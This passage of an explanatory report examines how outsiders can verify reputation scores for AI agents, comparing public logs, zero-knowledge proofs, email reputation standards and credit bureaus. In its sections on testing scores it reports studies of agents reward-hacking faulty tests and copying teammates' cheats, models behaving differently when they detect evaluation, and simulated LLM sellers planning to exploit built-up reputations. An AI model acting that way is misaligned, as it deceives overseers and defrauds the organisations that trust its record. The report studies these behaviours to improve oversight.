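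4. Calculate the confidence, 5 / (5 + 3) = 0.625, and the score, 0.625 × 0.714 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.634.

If Cairn showed 0.690 instead, the supplier would know that something was wrong. It could work out that the foundry's complaint had been left out, because the score without that complaint is 0.690.

The supplier has to use the right time as well as the right ratings. A score saved on Thursday would still be 0.634 on Sunday, when a fresh reading would give 0.576. Chard and colleagues advise treating each score as an observation with a date.

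Recomputing a score takes very little computing power. Cairn held 933 ratings of tools and data sources when the researchers tested its search function, and an ordinary laptop could replay millions. The main drawback is the loss of confidentiality, because everyone else can read the records.

The supplier still depends heavily on the team that runs Cairn, because the team hosts the log and issues the keys that reporters need to submit ratings. If the team deleted the foundry's complaint, the published score and the supplier's replay would both be 0.690, and the supplier would find nothing wrong. If it refused the foundry a key, the foundry couldn't submit a complaint at all. *AgentReputation* notes that signing the log wouldn't stop its operator from deleting records, and proposes recording commitments to the evidence on a blockchain that no participant controls. This would reveal a later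 deletion, but not a complaint that never entered the log.

theCUBE Research proposes that no organisation should both supply the evidence and issue the verdict. Replay makes this separation practical, because a rival scorer can take over the calculation without collecting the records again. Chard and colleagues make use of the same property to test new scoring rules on old ratings. If the Cairn team shut the service down, anyone with a copy of the log could keep calculating scores, although reporters would need somewhere new to send their ratings.

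Replay also repeats only the arithmetic. If a language model rated an agent's work 0.8, the supplier can confirm how that rating affected the score, but the model might give a different rating if run again.

### MolTrust and the oracle problem

In MolTrust's *Trust Without Trusting* (May 2026, revised June 2026), Kroehl considers who supplies the inputs to a rule that anyone can run. If the rule requires that enough independent companies rely on a marketplace, somebody has to count the companies and decide which are independent. Whoever does this can determine the result, and in effect becomes the new central authority. Kroehl calls this the oracle problem.

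Kroehl rejects three candidates for the job. A trusted person may leave or sell the company, a single blockchain may halt or split, and an attacker or a government may shut down a single running service. The proposed alternative, the Combined Evidence Protocol, would publish data about the relying parties in permanent storage and put the root of a Merkle tree of the data on several blockchains. Anyone could then download the data, check it against the root and apply a rule with five conditions:

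| Condition | Test network | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait after MolTrust fixes the thresholds, with no valid veto | 31 days | 31 days |
| Minimum number of relying parties that pass a filter for fake identities | 11 | 101 |
| Minimum number of independent clusters of relying parties | 3 | 4 |
| Maximum share of voting weight for one party | 10% | 10% |
| Maximum share for one cluster | 34% or a looser limit | 33% |

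The rule gives a positive result only if all five conditions hold, which makes it harder to cheat than a simple count. Someone who created 101 fake companies would also have to make them look unrelated, spread the voting weight among them and wait a month while others could object.

Because the thresholds are public, outsiders can also check whether they make sense. If the cluster limit is 34%, 11 parties in three clusters can't pass, although Kroehl writes that both sets of thresholds can be satisfied. At least one cluster would have three members or fewer, so it could hold at most 30%. Even if the other two held 34% each, the total would be only 98%. A twelfth party would fix this. On the full network, three clusters could hold 33% each and a fourth the remaining 1%, so requiring four clusters adds little to requiring three.

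The test of independence is also fairly lenient. The rule puts two relying parties in the same cluster if the overlap between their endorsers, measured by the Jaccard coefficient, reaches a threshold of 0.8. The coefficient is normally the number of endorsers they share divided by the number of distinct endorsers they have between them. Two companies with ten endorsers each would have a coefficient of 9/11, or 0.82, if they shared nine, and 8/12, or 0.67, if they shared eight. Colluding companies could therefore share most of their endorsers and still count as independent.

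Kroehl argues that the protocol dissolves the oracle problem because anybody can recompute the result. Anybody can repeat the final calculation, but not the steps that produce its inputs. The rule excludes any relying party whose trust score is too low or that fails the filter for fake identities, and MolTrust's registry supplies both the scores and the filter. A veto counts only if the objector passes the same filter. If the registry wrongly marked a critic as fake, everyone who repeated the calculation would get the same wrong answer. Publication still helps, because the mistake would be public and the critic could point it out.

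The protocol also has a narrower purpose than the title suggests. Kroehl intends it to audit whether the owner of a boundary, such as a marketplace that decides which agents to admit, followed its own published admission rules. It doesn't calculate the agents' trust scores, which come from MolTrust's registry, run by a single organisation. The five conditions wouldn't help a supplier check an agent's score of 82.

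The rule seems incomplete even as an audit of admissions. All five conditions describe the relying parties, so a marketplace could meet them all and still have turned away a qualified agent. To detect this, an outsider would need the agent's application, the admission rule and the marketplace's decision. MolTrust already issues signed verdicts, which anyone can recompute, on whether an agent's action fits its authorisation. A similar record of each admission would be more relevant than the number of clusters.

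Kroehl thinks the protocol would be most useful in a consortium of equals who don't trust one another. The protocol isn't yet in force. The calculation runs on the test network, but MolTrust still has to build the register of relying parties and the system for recording roots on several blockchains. If MolTrust disappeared after building these, the published data would survive, and anyone could reproduce the old results. But a company that joined late would need a trustworthy recent starting point for checking the history, and Kroehl lists providing one as an open problem.

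Kroehl compares the protocol to optimistic rollups, which process transactions outside a blockchain and let anyone challenge a false result and potentially overturn it. Under MolTrust's voluntary convention, by contrast, someone who finds that a marketplace broke its rules can only tell others and stop dealing with it.

### The scorer proves its calculation

The foundry and the buyer may not want to put their records in a public log. A scorer could keep the records private and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied the published rule:

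1. Each reporter signs its record and sends it to the scorer.
2. The scorer arranges the records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root, which commits it to those records.
3. The scorer calculates the score and proves that it has records matching the root, that each has a valid signature from a reporter on a published list, and that the rule turns them into 82.
4. The supplier checks the proof against the root, the list, the rule and the score.

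The proof must cover the reporters' signatures. Otherwise, the scorer could invent 847 favourable records and give a valid proof that they produce a score of 82. The scorer must also publish the root in a place where everyone sees the same value.

A proof of this kind would expose a scorer that secretly added points for a paying customer, but not one that discarded the foundry's complaint before building the tree. The foundry could discover the omission by asking for an inclusion proof, but the supplier wouldn't know to ask for one.

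The scorer does most of the computation. Averaging 847 numbers takes 846 additions and a division. The proof must cover these and 847 hashes of records, 846 hashes of pairs and 847 signature checks, each of which takes far more computation to prove than an addition. *AgentReputation* lists this computing overhead among the obstacles to private verification. A weighted average seems manageable, because the scorer can prepare the proof before anyone asks for it. A rule that requires a large language model to read every record would take much more computation to prove.

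The faster alternative is for the scorer to run the published program on trusted hardware, which signs a statement linking the program, the root and the score. The program runs at close to normal speed, even if it includes a language model, but the supplier has to trust the processor's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the signing key. Some zero-knowledge systems have a similar weakness, because anyone who kept secret data from the initial setup could forge proofs.

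If the scorer disappears, its old proofs remain valid for the records and date they cover, but nobody can produce new ones until the reporters send their records to someone else. The supplier also can't change the rule itself, so if it thinks late payments should count double, it has to ask the scorer to prove a different calculation.

### Every supplier keeps its own score

The supplier could do without a shared score. The agent would present its receipts, and the supplier would check the signatures, ignore receipts from reporters it doesn't recognise and apply its own rule. For ninety days' credit, the rule might be that the buyer paid no more than two of its last 50 credit invoices over a week late. The supplier would not have to verify anyone else's calculation, and it could keep using the rule if any other company failed. False and missing receipts would be as much of a problem as they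 are with a shared score.

Email has long worked in a similar way. Under a standard called DKIM, a message carries a signature that ties it to an internet domain, much as an agent's signature ties a request to its operator. As Levine (2025) pointed out on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, the signature does not show whether the message is wanted or malicious. To judge that, the recipient's mail provider needs to know something about the domain's reputation. Providers share the identity standard but make their own judgements, so the same message can reach the inbox at one provider and the junk folder at another.

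In 2013 the IETF also tried to standardise the exchange of reputations. *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (RFC 7070; Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) described how a mail server could send a verified domain name to a reputation service, which would return a rating from 0 to 1 for how strongly it agreed with some claim about the domain. The mail server would then combine the rating with its own rules. Three companion standards, RFC 7071 to RFC 7073, defined the data format, the query and the details for email.

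The architecture deliberately did not specify how a service collects its data or calculates its ratings. Each field of use would have its own defined scale, so that a receiver could change services without having to learn a new scale. Borenstein and Kucherawy warned that services might be biased and suggested that receivers could use only those that disclosed something about their methods. They also observed that bad actors tend to adopt authentication faster than good ones, hoping receivers will mistake a verified name for a trustworthy one. Sellers of agent identity should expect bad actors to adopt their products early for the same reason.

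The standards seem to have had little uptake. Bortzmeyer (2013), in *RFC 7071 : A Media Type for Reputation Interchange*, noted when they came out that few public services offered the new format. IANA's *Reputation Parameters* (2013), the official register of uses, lists only email. The designers also had websites, shops and plumbers in mind, but none of those has an entry. The register last changed in November 2013, less than two months after its creation, and has no expert assigned to review new entries. The working group behind the standards, the IETF's *Reputation Services (repute)*, has concluded. Some services may still use the format privately, since they could do so without registering anything new. One likely reason for the low uptake is that the standards made ratings easy to request but gave users no reason to trust them.

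Without a widely shared service, each receiver has to judge senders for itself, which takes a lot of resources. A contributor to the ietf-smtp mailing list (2021) wrote that a large mail provider might be able to maintain its own reputation database but smaller ones would not, and doubted that even the large ones would do it well. The machine-parts supplier is in a weaker position than a small mail provider. If it meets 40 new purchasing agents a year and 5% of them default, it sees two defaults a year, which is far too few to tell a good rule from a bad one. A mail provider may handle 40 new senders in a minute, and a mistake usually puts one message in the wrong folder rather than losing £8,000 of castings.

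Local judgement can also be as secret as any central score. Another contributor to NANOG, who signs as Mike, complained that outsiders don't know what mail providers do with reputation. Google has shown senders their Gmail reputation on a dashboard, but in 2025 EmailKarma's *google postmaster tools v1 retires* relayed Google's announcement that it was retiring the dashboards for domain and IP-address reputation. Spam Resource's *Google* (2025) later reported that Google had delayed the final shutdown of the old interface, and Google's help page *Postmaster Tools dashboards* still listed reputation among the available data in mid-2026. It is unclear from these sources what senders can now see, and Google can change it at any time. Similarly, an honest purchasing agent that 30 suppliers turned away might never find out why, and it would have 30 separate decisions to challenge.

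So far, the standards for AI agents leave out reputation, as email's did. The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* group excludes it. The charter also excludes interfaces between agents, so the group's standards wouldn't apply if the supplier took orders through its own agent.

A small supplier could score agents without building its own reputation database or accepting somebody else's number. It could run a published rule on open records and change only the one or two weights it cares about. This would take much less work than the email contributor had in mind, if enough organisations made their records available.

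The table compares what the supplier can check for itself under each design.

| Design | Origin | Evidence | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed score from one scorer | Yes, with the scorer's public key | No | Only if the scorer publishes its formula and inputs |
| Several independent scanners | Yes, for each scanner's ratings | No, and the agent chooses what the scanners see | The final step, if the supplier keeps the signed ratings |
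| Public log with a fixed rule | Yes if reporters sign their records; otherwise the host has to vouch for them | It can read the records, but not tell whether they are true or complete | Yes, exactly |
| Zero-knowledge proof or trusted hardware | Yes, for the score, and for hidden records if the proof covers their signatures | Only that the scorer used the records it committed to | Yes, but with hardware it must trust the processor's maker |
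| No shared score | Yes, for each signed receipt | It can read the receipts it gets, but not tell whether they are true or complete | The supplier does the calculation itself |

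## Testing whether a score predicts conduct

Anyone could recompute a score that gave each agent ten points for every vowel in its name, but the score would not predict how the agent behaves. Tomašev and colleagues call reputation a "predictive signal", and the only way to find out whether a particular score is predictive is to compare it with later events.

### Turning a score into a forecast

To test a score, somebody has to name an outcome and a period, then turn the score into a probability of that outcome. For the supplier, the outcome might be paying an invoice more than 30 days late within the next six months. The scorer would find past agents that scored between 80 and 84 and count how many paid that late within six months of being scored. If 4% did, the scorer would forecast a 4% chance of late payment for an agent with a score of 82. The scorer then has to make forecasts for other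 agents and wait for the results, because testing the forecast on the agents it was based on would prove little.

Good forecasts are calibrated and discriminate between agents. They are calibrated if about 4% of the agents given a 4% chance of paying late do so. They discriminate if the agents that pay late had higher forecasts than the others. A scorer that gave every agent the average rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between agents. A ranking can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that states its confidence in each of its code reviews. If those confidence levels rank the reviews well, a team can accept the more confident half automatically and have people check the rest.

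The Brier score measures both properties together. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.9 that a buyer will pay on time scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the buyer does, and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. The scorer averages these scores over many forecasts, and a lower average is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, explains that this rewards honesty because the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If the true probability is 0.9, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.09, while a forecast of 0.8 or 1.0 has an expected score of 0.10.

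Brier scores are easy to misread when the event is rare. If 1% of agents default, a scorer that forecasts 1% for every agent gets 0.0099, which looks very good. Suppose a better scorer identifies a tenth of the agents as risky, and 5.5% of these default compared with 0.5% of the rest. Knowing which agents are 11 times as likely to default is very useful, but it lowers the Brier score by only 2%, to 0.0097. A supplier should therefore compare any Brier score with the one for forecasting the average, and look at the default rate in each band of scores.

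AgentLair's score of 41 out of 100 can't have a Brier score because it doesn't give the probability of a specific outcome over a set period. AgentLair could point out that 41 is low if the agent deleted a customer's files tomorrow, or that it is above the starting score of 30 if the agent worked perfectly for a year. The published confidence of 0.999 isn't a forecast either. Somebody with the scores and later records of several hundred agents could still test whether agents with low scores misbehave more often.

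### What 847 clean sessions can show

Suppose that none of the older purchasing agent's 847 sessions harmed anyone. If the chance of harm in each session is *p*, the chance of 847 clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^847. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/847) = 0.0035, or 0.35%

The record is therefore compatible with an agent that does harm about once in 283 sessions. Dividing 3 by the number of clean sessions gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean sessions. At 20 sessions a day, that is just over four years, and few operators will keep the same model for that long.

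Whether 0.35% is low enough depends on what the supplier could lose. On an £8,000 order, the expected loss is at most £28, which the profit should easily cover. On confidential drawings worth £2 million, it is at most £7,000.

The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent and alike. If the agent consistently cheats some customers and treats the rest honestly, its record is closer to 14 observations than to 847, because it has dealt with only 14 organisations. The upper bound on the share of customers it cheats is then 19%. This figure is more relevant to the supplier, which would be the fifteenth customer.

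A scorer could pool the records of agents that run the same software. A thousand agents with 847 clean sessions each would lower the upper bound to about 3.5 in a million. But that bound applies to the average agent, and the supplier would learn little from it about whether a particular operator had instructed its own agent to cheat.

An agent's success on one run can be a poor guide to its next run, even when no one is dishonest. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested five agent configurations on 108 tasks and repeated the runs. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed score bands over five runs.

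### Good records before bad conduct

An agent can build its record on easy work. If all 847 of its sessions were stationery purchases, the upper bound on its rate of harm when buying machined parts on credit is still 100%.

The size of the orders matters too. A cheat might pay promptly for fifty £100 orders to get £8,000 of credit. Those payments cost it very little, since it received the goods.

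*Tempting the Agent* models the choice between honesty and a single large theft. A better reputation brings an agent more business, so it has more to lose by cheating, but it also has more to steal. Suppose the agent can either steal a share θ of the value customers entrust to it or earn a fee *f* on that value every period, and it discounts future income by a factor of β per period. If reputations change slowly and there are no deposits to forfeit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when θ is greater than *f* / (1 − β).

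The paper's numerical example uses a θ of 70% and a fee of 6%. If β is 0.95, the endless stream of fees is worth 120% of the value entrusted, so a better reputation strengthens the case for honesty. If β is 0.90, the fees are worth 60%, and a better reputation strengthens the case for theft. The supplier most needs a warning when an operator is short of cash or about to close. Such an operator has a low β, so this may also be when its good record is most misleading.

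Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. They probed the sellers' intentions before each acted. On average over five runs, every seller planned to exploit the end of the game, 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity, and 23% to build up a reputation cheaply and exploit it. Intentions are weaker evidence than frauds, and real markets rarely have an announced last round, but an operator may know that it is about to leave. Lei and colleagues cite earlier research which found that negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left.

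A good record can also make fraud easier, because the victim may check less. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), once a teammate had proved reliable, the more capable models checked its work roughly 60–85% less often than the same models without memory. A single failure made them check more again. The renewed checking limits the damage from a careless partner, but an agent that needs to cheat only once can wait until its partner checks less often.

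In the simulation by Chard and colleagues, Cairn flagged 95% of the camouflaged agents, which turned bad after a good start, and caught the rest in longer runs. These agents were relatively easy to detect because they failed everybody once they turned. A buyer that takes one large order on credit and disappears would leave no such series of failures. Under Cairn's rule, an agent with ten perfect ratings from one day could fail ten customers that day before its score fell back to a newcomer's 0.5. The flagged agents also kept returning, because they got little work, their bad ratings faded, and other agents tried them again. The scorer then had to flag them again.

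### A different model behind the same identity

An operator can replace its agent's model or rewrite its instructions without changing the agent's key, domain name or record. The change may be an innocent upgrade, but the 847 sessions in the record came from the agent as it was before the change.

Several research groups have tried to identify a model from its behaviour. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a coding agent three pairs of tasks that reveal whether it checks its own edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the specification conflicts with the tests. They then compare its behaviour with earlier runs of known models. With 24 known models, the method chose the right one 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the software that ran the agent. When they added models without reference runs, balanced accuracy, which averages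 the success rates on known and unknown models, was about 80%.

That accuracy is too low to justify accusing any service. Suppose that 2% of services have secretly switched to an unknown model, and that the method is right 80% of the time for both honest and dishonest services. Among 1,000 services, it would correctly flag 16 of the 20 that had switched and wrongly flag 196 of the 980 that hadn't, so only about 8% of the flagged services would have switched. Wang and colleagues rightly describe their results as behavioural evidence, not proof of which model is running.

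*AgentProv* (2026) compares an agent's tool choices with those of a trusted reference. It detected when one model version had been substituted for the other in all 630 pairs tested. It also found that tests based on a model's text can wrongly indicate a substitution when an honest provider has only added its own instructions.

An intermediary that replaces the model only some of the time is harder to detect. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested conversations in which an intermediary sent some or all turns to a different model. After eight turns, the method detected 100% of cases when the intermediary had replaced every turn, about 79% when it had replaced half, and about 35% when it had replaced a quarter. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that are unusual for the claimed model. The reasoning is that an honest change of settings mostly shifts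 all the answers together, while occasional substitution produces a few unusual ones.

These methods are designed for customers who can send test questions to a model. The supplier receives only orders, so it would need the buyer's cooperation to test the model, and even then a dishonest operator could keep the old model for tests and use a new one for orders. A test of the model's identity may also ignore changes in its instructions by design, even though one added line could make the same model dispute invoices in bad faith. It would be more practical for the operator to sign a statement of the model version and a hash of the instructions with each receipt. The scorer could then give less weight to evidence from before a change.

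### Conduct under observation and in company

The agent's record contains only sessions that somebody observed. Research cited by Tomašev and colleagues shows that frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. An operator can also tell its agent to treat organisations known to report well. To check for this, a scorer could use disguised tests, as shops do with mystery shoppers, or compare how the agent treats organisations that report with how it treats those that don't.

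An agent's behaviour may also depend on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to write code that merely satisfied the faulty test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

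When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A scorer that had observed only solo work would have forecast a 7% chance of cheating. For agents that had seen an accepted cheat, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

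Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The effect of seeing a cheat also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

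In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw unlabelled work from six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. Cheating doesn't always spread, however, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the networks' second problem.

Conduct depends heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

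All these experiments involved programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They don't show that purchasing agents would learn from one another to dispute invoices, but they give the supplier a reason to ask whether the buyer's agent works alone or reads other agents' records. Agents that share a record may start to misbehave together, in which case their clean sessions are not independent evidence.

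### Penalties for wrong forecasts

Pico writes that AgentLair already uses Brier scores to penalise the scorer for wrong forecasts, and that agents forfeit capital for "attested misbehaviour". The post gives no results and doesn't identify who attests to the misbehaviour. It is also unclear what the Brier penalty applies to, since the only agent score the post reports is 41.

A penalty of this kind deters large lies much better than small ones, because the expected cost of a lie grows with the square of the exaggeration. Suppose a scorer must pay £1,000 times the Brier score of each forecast. A forecast of a 0.9 chance that a buyer will pay on time then costs the scorer £10 if the buyer does and £810 if not. If the true chance is 0.9 and the scorer says 0.95, its expected penalty rises by only £2.50. A buyer that wanted better credit terms would gladly pay the scorer more than that for the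 higher forecast. Larger penalties would make inflated forecasts more expensive to buy, but would also expose honest scorers to heavy losses from bad luck.

Testing a score also requires a record of what happened. If the scorer keeps that record, it can make its forecasts look more accurate than they were, for example by recording a late payment as a settled dispute. The supplier should look for a record from another source, such as a bank.

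### Who rules on a forfeited stake

A stake is money that an operator locks up and loses if its agent misbehaves. In some of their simulated markets, Lei and colleagues let sellers back their claims about quality with a stake. A seller earned $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from selling a low-quality product as high-quality. If the seller had staked $8 on the claim, a buyer could pay $1 to challenge it, and a seller caught lying had a net loss of $2. With these figures, lying earns less on average than honest high-quality work if buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of the false claims.

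With stakes, average counterfeit sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0, although results varied widely across the five runs. Both buyers and sellers were better off. Stakes had a much smaller effect in a separate test where sellers faced a price war, reducing counterfeit sales from 9.8 to 8.0.

The simulation used each product's true quality to settle challenges, so every challenge got the right answer. Real disputes need a judge. A program could settle a dispute over a late payment if the due date and the payment were both on a public ledger, but it couldn't settle one about porous castings. Xiong and colleagues suggest that people who rate agents could put up stakes and lose them after a successful dispute, but they don't specify who would decide it. If the supplier decided, it could take a buyer's stake just by complaining. If the scorer decided, it might favour a paying customer. As with validators,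 it seems best for the two sides to agree on an arbitrator before the order, but then both have to trust the arbitrator.

Stakes also favour wealthy operators. Locking up £8,000 for a year costs a company £400 if it borrows at 5% and £1,600 if it borrows at 20%, however honest it is. In the model in *Tempting the Agent*, larger stakes generally make cheating profitable in fewer situations, but the locked money also makes honest work less profitable. An agent that earns a 6% fee, must stake 65% of the value it handles, and pays 10% per period for capital loses money on honest work, because the stake costs it 6.5% of that value. *Tempting the Agent* excludes such extreme cases from its result and warns that excessive stakes could defeat their own purpose.

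A stake protects a supplier only up to its share of the money. If a buyer pledges the same £8,000 to ten suppliers and cheats them all, each may recover only £800. A supplier with sole claim to the £8,000 hardly needs a score, because it can recover its loss however the agent behaves. A wealthy operator can therefore secure a deal by putting up a stake, without helping the supplier predict how its agent will behave.

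### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested a deployed agent score against what the agents did later. Chard and colleagues came closest with a study of Moltbook, the social network for agents. They had a language model rate three comments from each of 5,000 agents. On average, 73% of the agents scored above 0.65 and 10% scored below 0.35, and the ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' upvotes. The ratings evidently measured something other than popularity, but the study didn't check whether they predicted anything. A first step would have been to use each agent's first two comments to predict the rating of the third. Xiong and colleagues, who studied the largest open registry, left for future work the question of whether manipulated scores cause financial losses.

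A scorer could run a fairly simple test by publishing a hash of its forecasts for 2,000 purchasing agents in January. In July, it could reveal the forecasts along with independent records of which agents had paid more than 30 days late. Because one hash would cover all 2,000 forecasts, the scorer couldn't drop the wrong ones without being detected. If 5% paid late, the 100 late payers should be enough to show whether late payment was concentrated among agents with low scores. The scorer should also compare its forecasts with a simple rule, such as the share of each agent's past invoices that it paid late. If thirteen signals can't predict late payment better than that rule, the supplier should use the rule.

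As in Cairn's simulation, the main difficulty is that agents everyone avoids produce no new evidence. Small prepaid orders wouldn't solve this here, because the test has to show whether low-scoring agents repay credit. Some suppliers would have to give credit to a random sample of these agents, and the scorer could cover the losses. If 100 agents each received £200 of credit and 20 repaid nothing, the losses would be £4,000, a modest sum for a company that sells scores.

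## Closed scores and open evidence: the comparison with credit bureaus

Credit scores have been shown to predict people's later behaviour, which has not yet been shown for agent scores. For a 2007 report to Congress, the US Federal Reserve Board compared about 300,000 people's credit records from June 2003 with their records 18 months later. Two commercial scores with secret formulas predicted who would fall behind on payments, both overall and within the major demographic groups. A lender can therefore get a useful forecast from a score it can't check. Several companies now sell closed scores for agents, meaning scores whose inputs or formula only the scorer can see. Critics of these scores cite the credit bureaus as a warning.

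### How a credit bureau works

The first large American credit agency rated businesses, not consumers. Lewis Tappan, a New York merchant, opened it in 1841, and correspondents around the country reported to it which traders paid their debts. It later became part of Dun & Bradstreet, which still rates companies. Pullen, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes the methods of early agencies as a mixture of spying and local gossip.

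Lux, Mistry and Zoltak (2025), in *Addressing the Challenges of Credit Reporting*, describe how the modern American system for consumers works:

1. Lenders and debt collectors, which the industry calls furnishers, regularly send the bureaus details of each customer's accounts and payments.
2. A bureau adds the details to its file on that customer. The three largest bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold files on more than 200 million people.
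3. A scoring model turns the file into a number, usually from 300 to 850. FICO and VantageScore supply the best-known models, and the bureaus also have their own.
4. A lender buys the file and the score, and often combines them with a model of its own.

FICO publishes rough weights, such as 35% for payment history and 30% for the amount owed, but nobody could calculate a score from them. Borrowers also can't tell which of the many scores a lender will use.

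In this system, the lenders are both the reporters and the relying parties, and the law generally doesn't force them to report. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, by Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli (1993), explains why they do so anyway. In its model, each lender knows its established local customers but can't judge people who have just moved to the area. Sharing records lets each lender judge the newcomers, but it also reveals its best customers to rivals, who can then compete for them. Sharing is therefore more attractive where people move often and less attractive where lenders fear new competitors.

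Purchasing agents approach new organisations all the time, so suppliers should have a lot to gain from sharing. But in the model, the foundry also has a reason to keep quiet about good customers. If it reports that a buyer always pays promptly, it helps other foundries compete for that buyer's orders.

Credit bureaus haven't solved the cold-start problem either. Lux and colleagues cite estimates that 28 million Americans have no credit file and another 21 million have only one or two accounts on file. FICO scores only people who have an account at least six months old, while VantageScore needs only one account of any age.

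### Errors in the files and in the scores

In a study published in 2013, the FTC had 1,001 people review 2,968 of their own credit reports with a trained helper and dispute any errors. Bureaus corrected an error for one person in five. Most of the errors did little damage, but about one person in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had a change of more than 100. The FTC estimated that 5% of consumers had errors that could make them pay more for things like car loans and insurance. In a follow-up study, most people with an unresolved dispute still believed their report was wrong.

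A correct file can also produce a wrong score. CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), from the US consumer finance regulator, describes how Equifax changed the code on one of its scoring servers on 17 March 2022. Some models then measured time from a fixed date instead of the current one, and Equifax didn't correct the fault until 8 April. By the company's own analysis, more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax also sold some of the miscalculated inputs, so scores that other companies derived from them may have been wrong too.

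AgentLair's hashing error, which took 13 points off its own agent's score, was the same sort of error as Equifax's on a much smaller scale. Anyone who could repeat the calculations would have found either error, but the lenders that bought Equifax's scores couldn't repeat them.

Equifax handles about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB found serious faults in its process. The company typically reduced a complaint to one or two numeric codes and sent it to the lender that had supplied the disputed record. The lender replied with a two-digit code, and in the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the reply without review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it. If a scorer for agents worked this way and the foundry wrongly reported a buyer for paying nine days late, the scorer would investigate by asking the foundry. Corrected errors could also reappear. If a lender sold a disputed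 debt, the new owner's report of it could get past Equifax's block on the original record.

The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, less than $25 for each person whose score was at least 10 points too low. The fine also covered Equifax's faulty handling of disputes. Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Complaints about credit reports have grown enormously, but they are a poor measure of the reports' accuracy. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) says the regulator received about 352,000 complaints of all kinds in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, and that 88% of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) reports that the CFPB blames credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints for people. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group,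 replies that the complaints reflect real mistakes. Both are probably partly right. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints as suspected fraud, though a single bureau accounted for more than 90% of those returns and may have been quicker than others to suspect fraud. But companies also closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints with some non-monetary relief, such as correcting a file.

### The legal checks on credit bureaus

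The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) partly protects people against these errors. Anyone can get a free copy of their report from each large bureau every year, and another if they ask within 60 days of being refused credit, insurance or a job. If they dispute an entry, the bureau must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify. The bureau must also follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".

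These rights help people check the evidence behind a score, but not the calculation. They can also be hard to use. Pullen points out that people have to document the mistake themselves, which is difficult for anyone who pays in cash or has lost their papers, and that bureaus often dismiss disputes as frivolous. One nurse who tried to remove another person's debts from her file received the same letter seven times. A jury awarded her $18.4 million in punitive damages, which a judge later cut to about $1.6 million.

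Most people won't sue, so they depend on the regulator. WTOP (2026) reported in May that the CFPB's latest staffing plan would leave its complaints team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025.

European law goes further, because it also covers the calculation of the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, if another company's decision depends on it. A bureau can therefore still be responsible when the lender makes the final choice.

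The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the customer was entitled to a description of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, and it might be better to explain how different data would have changed the result. For the purchasing agent, the scorer could say that without the late payment to the foundry, the score would have been 76 instead of 72, above the supplier's minimum of 75. The agent's operator could act on that without seeing the weights, but would still have to trust that the scorer treated other agents in the same way.

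A company can object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must then show the disputed information to a court or regulator in a closed procedure, and that body decides how much the customer may see.

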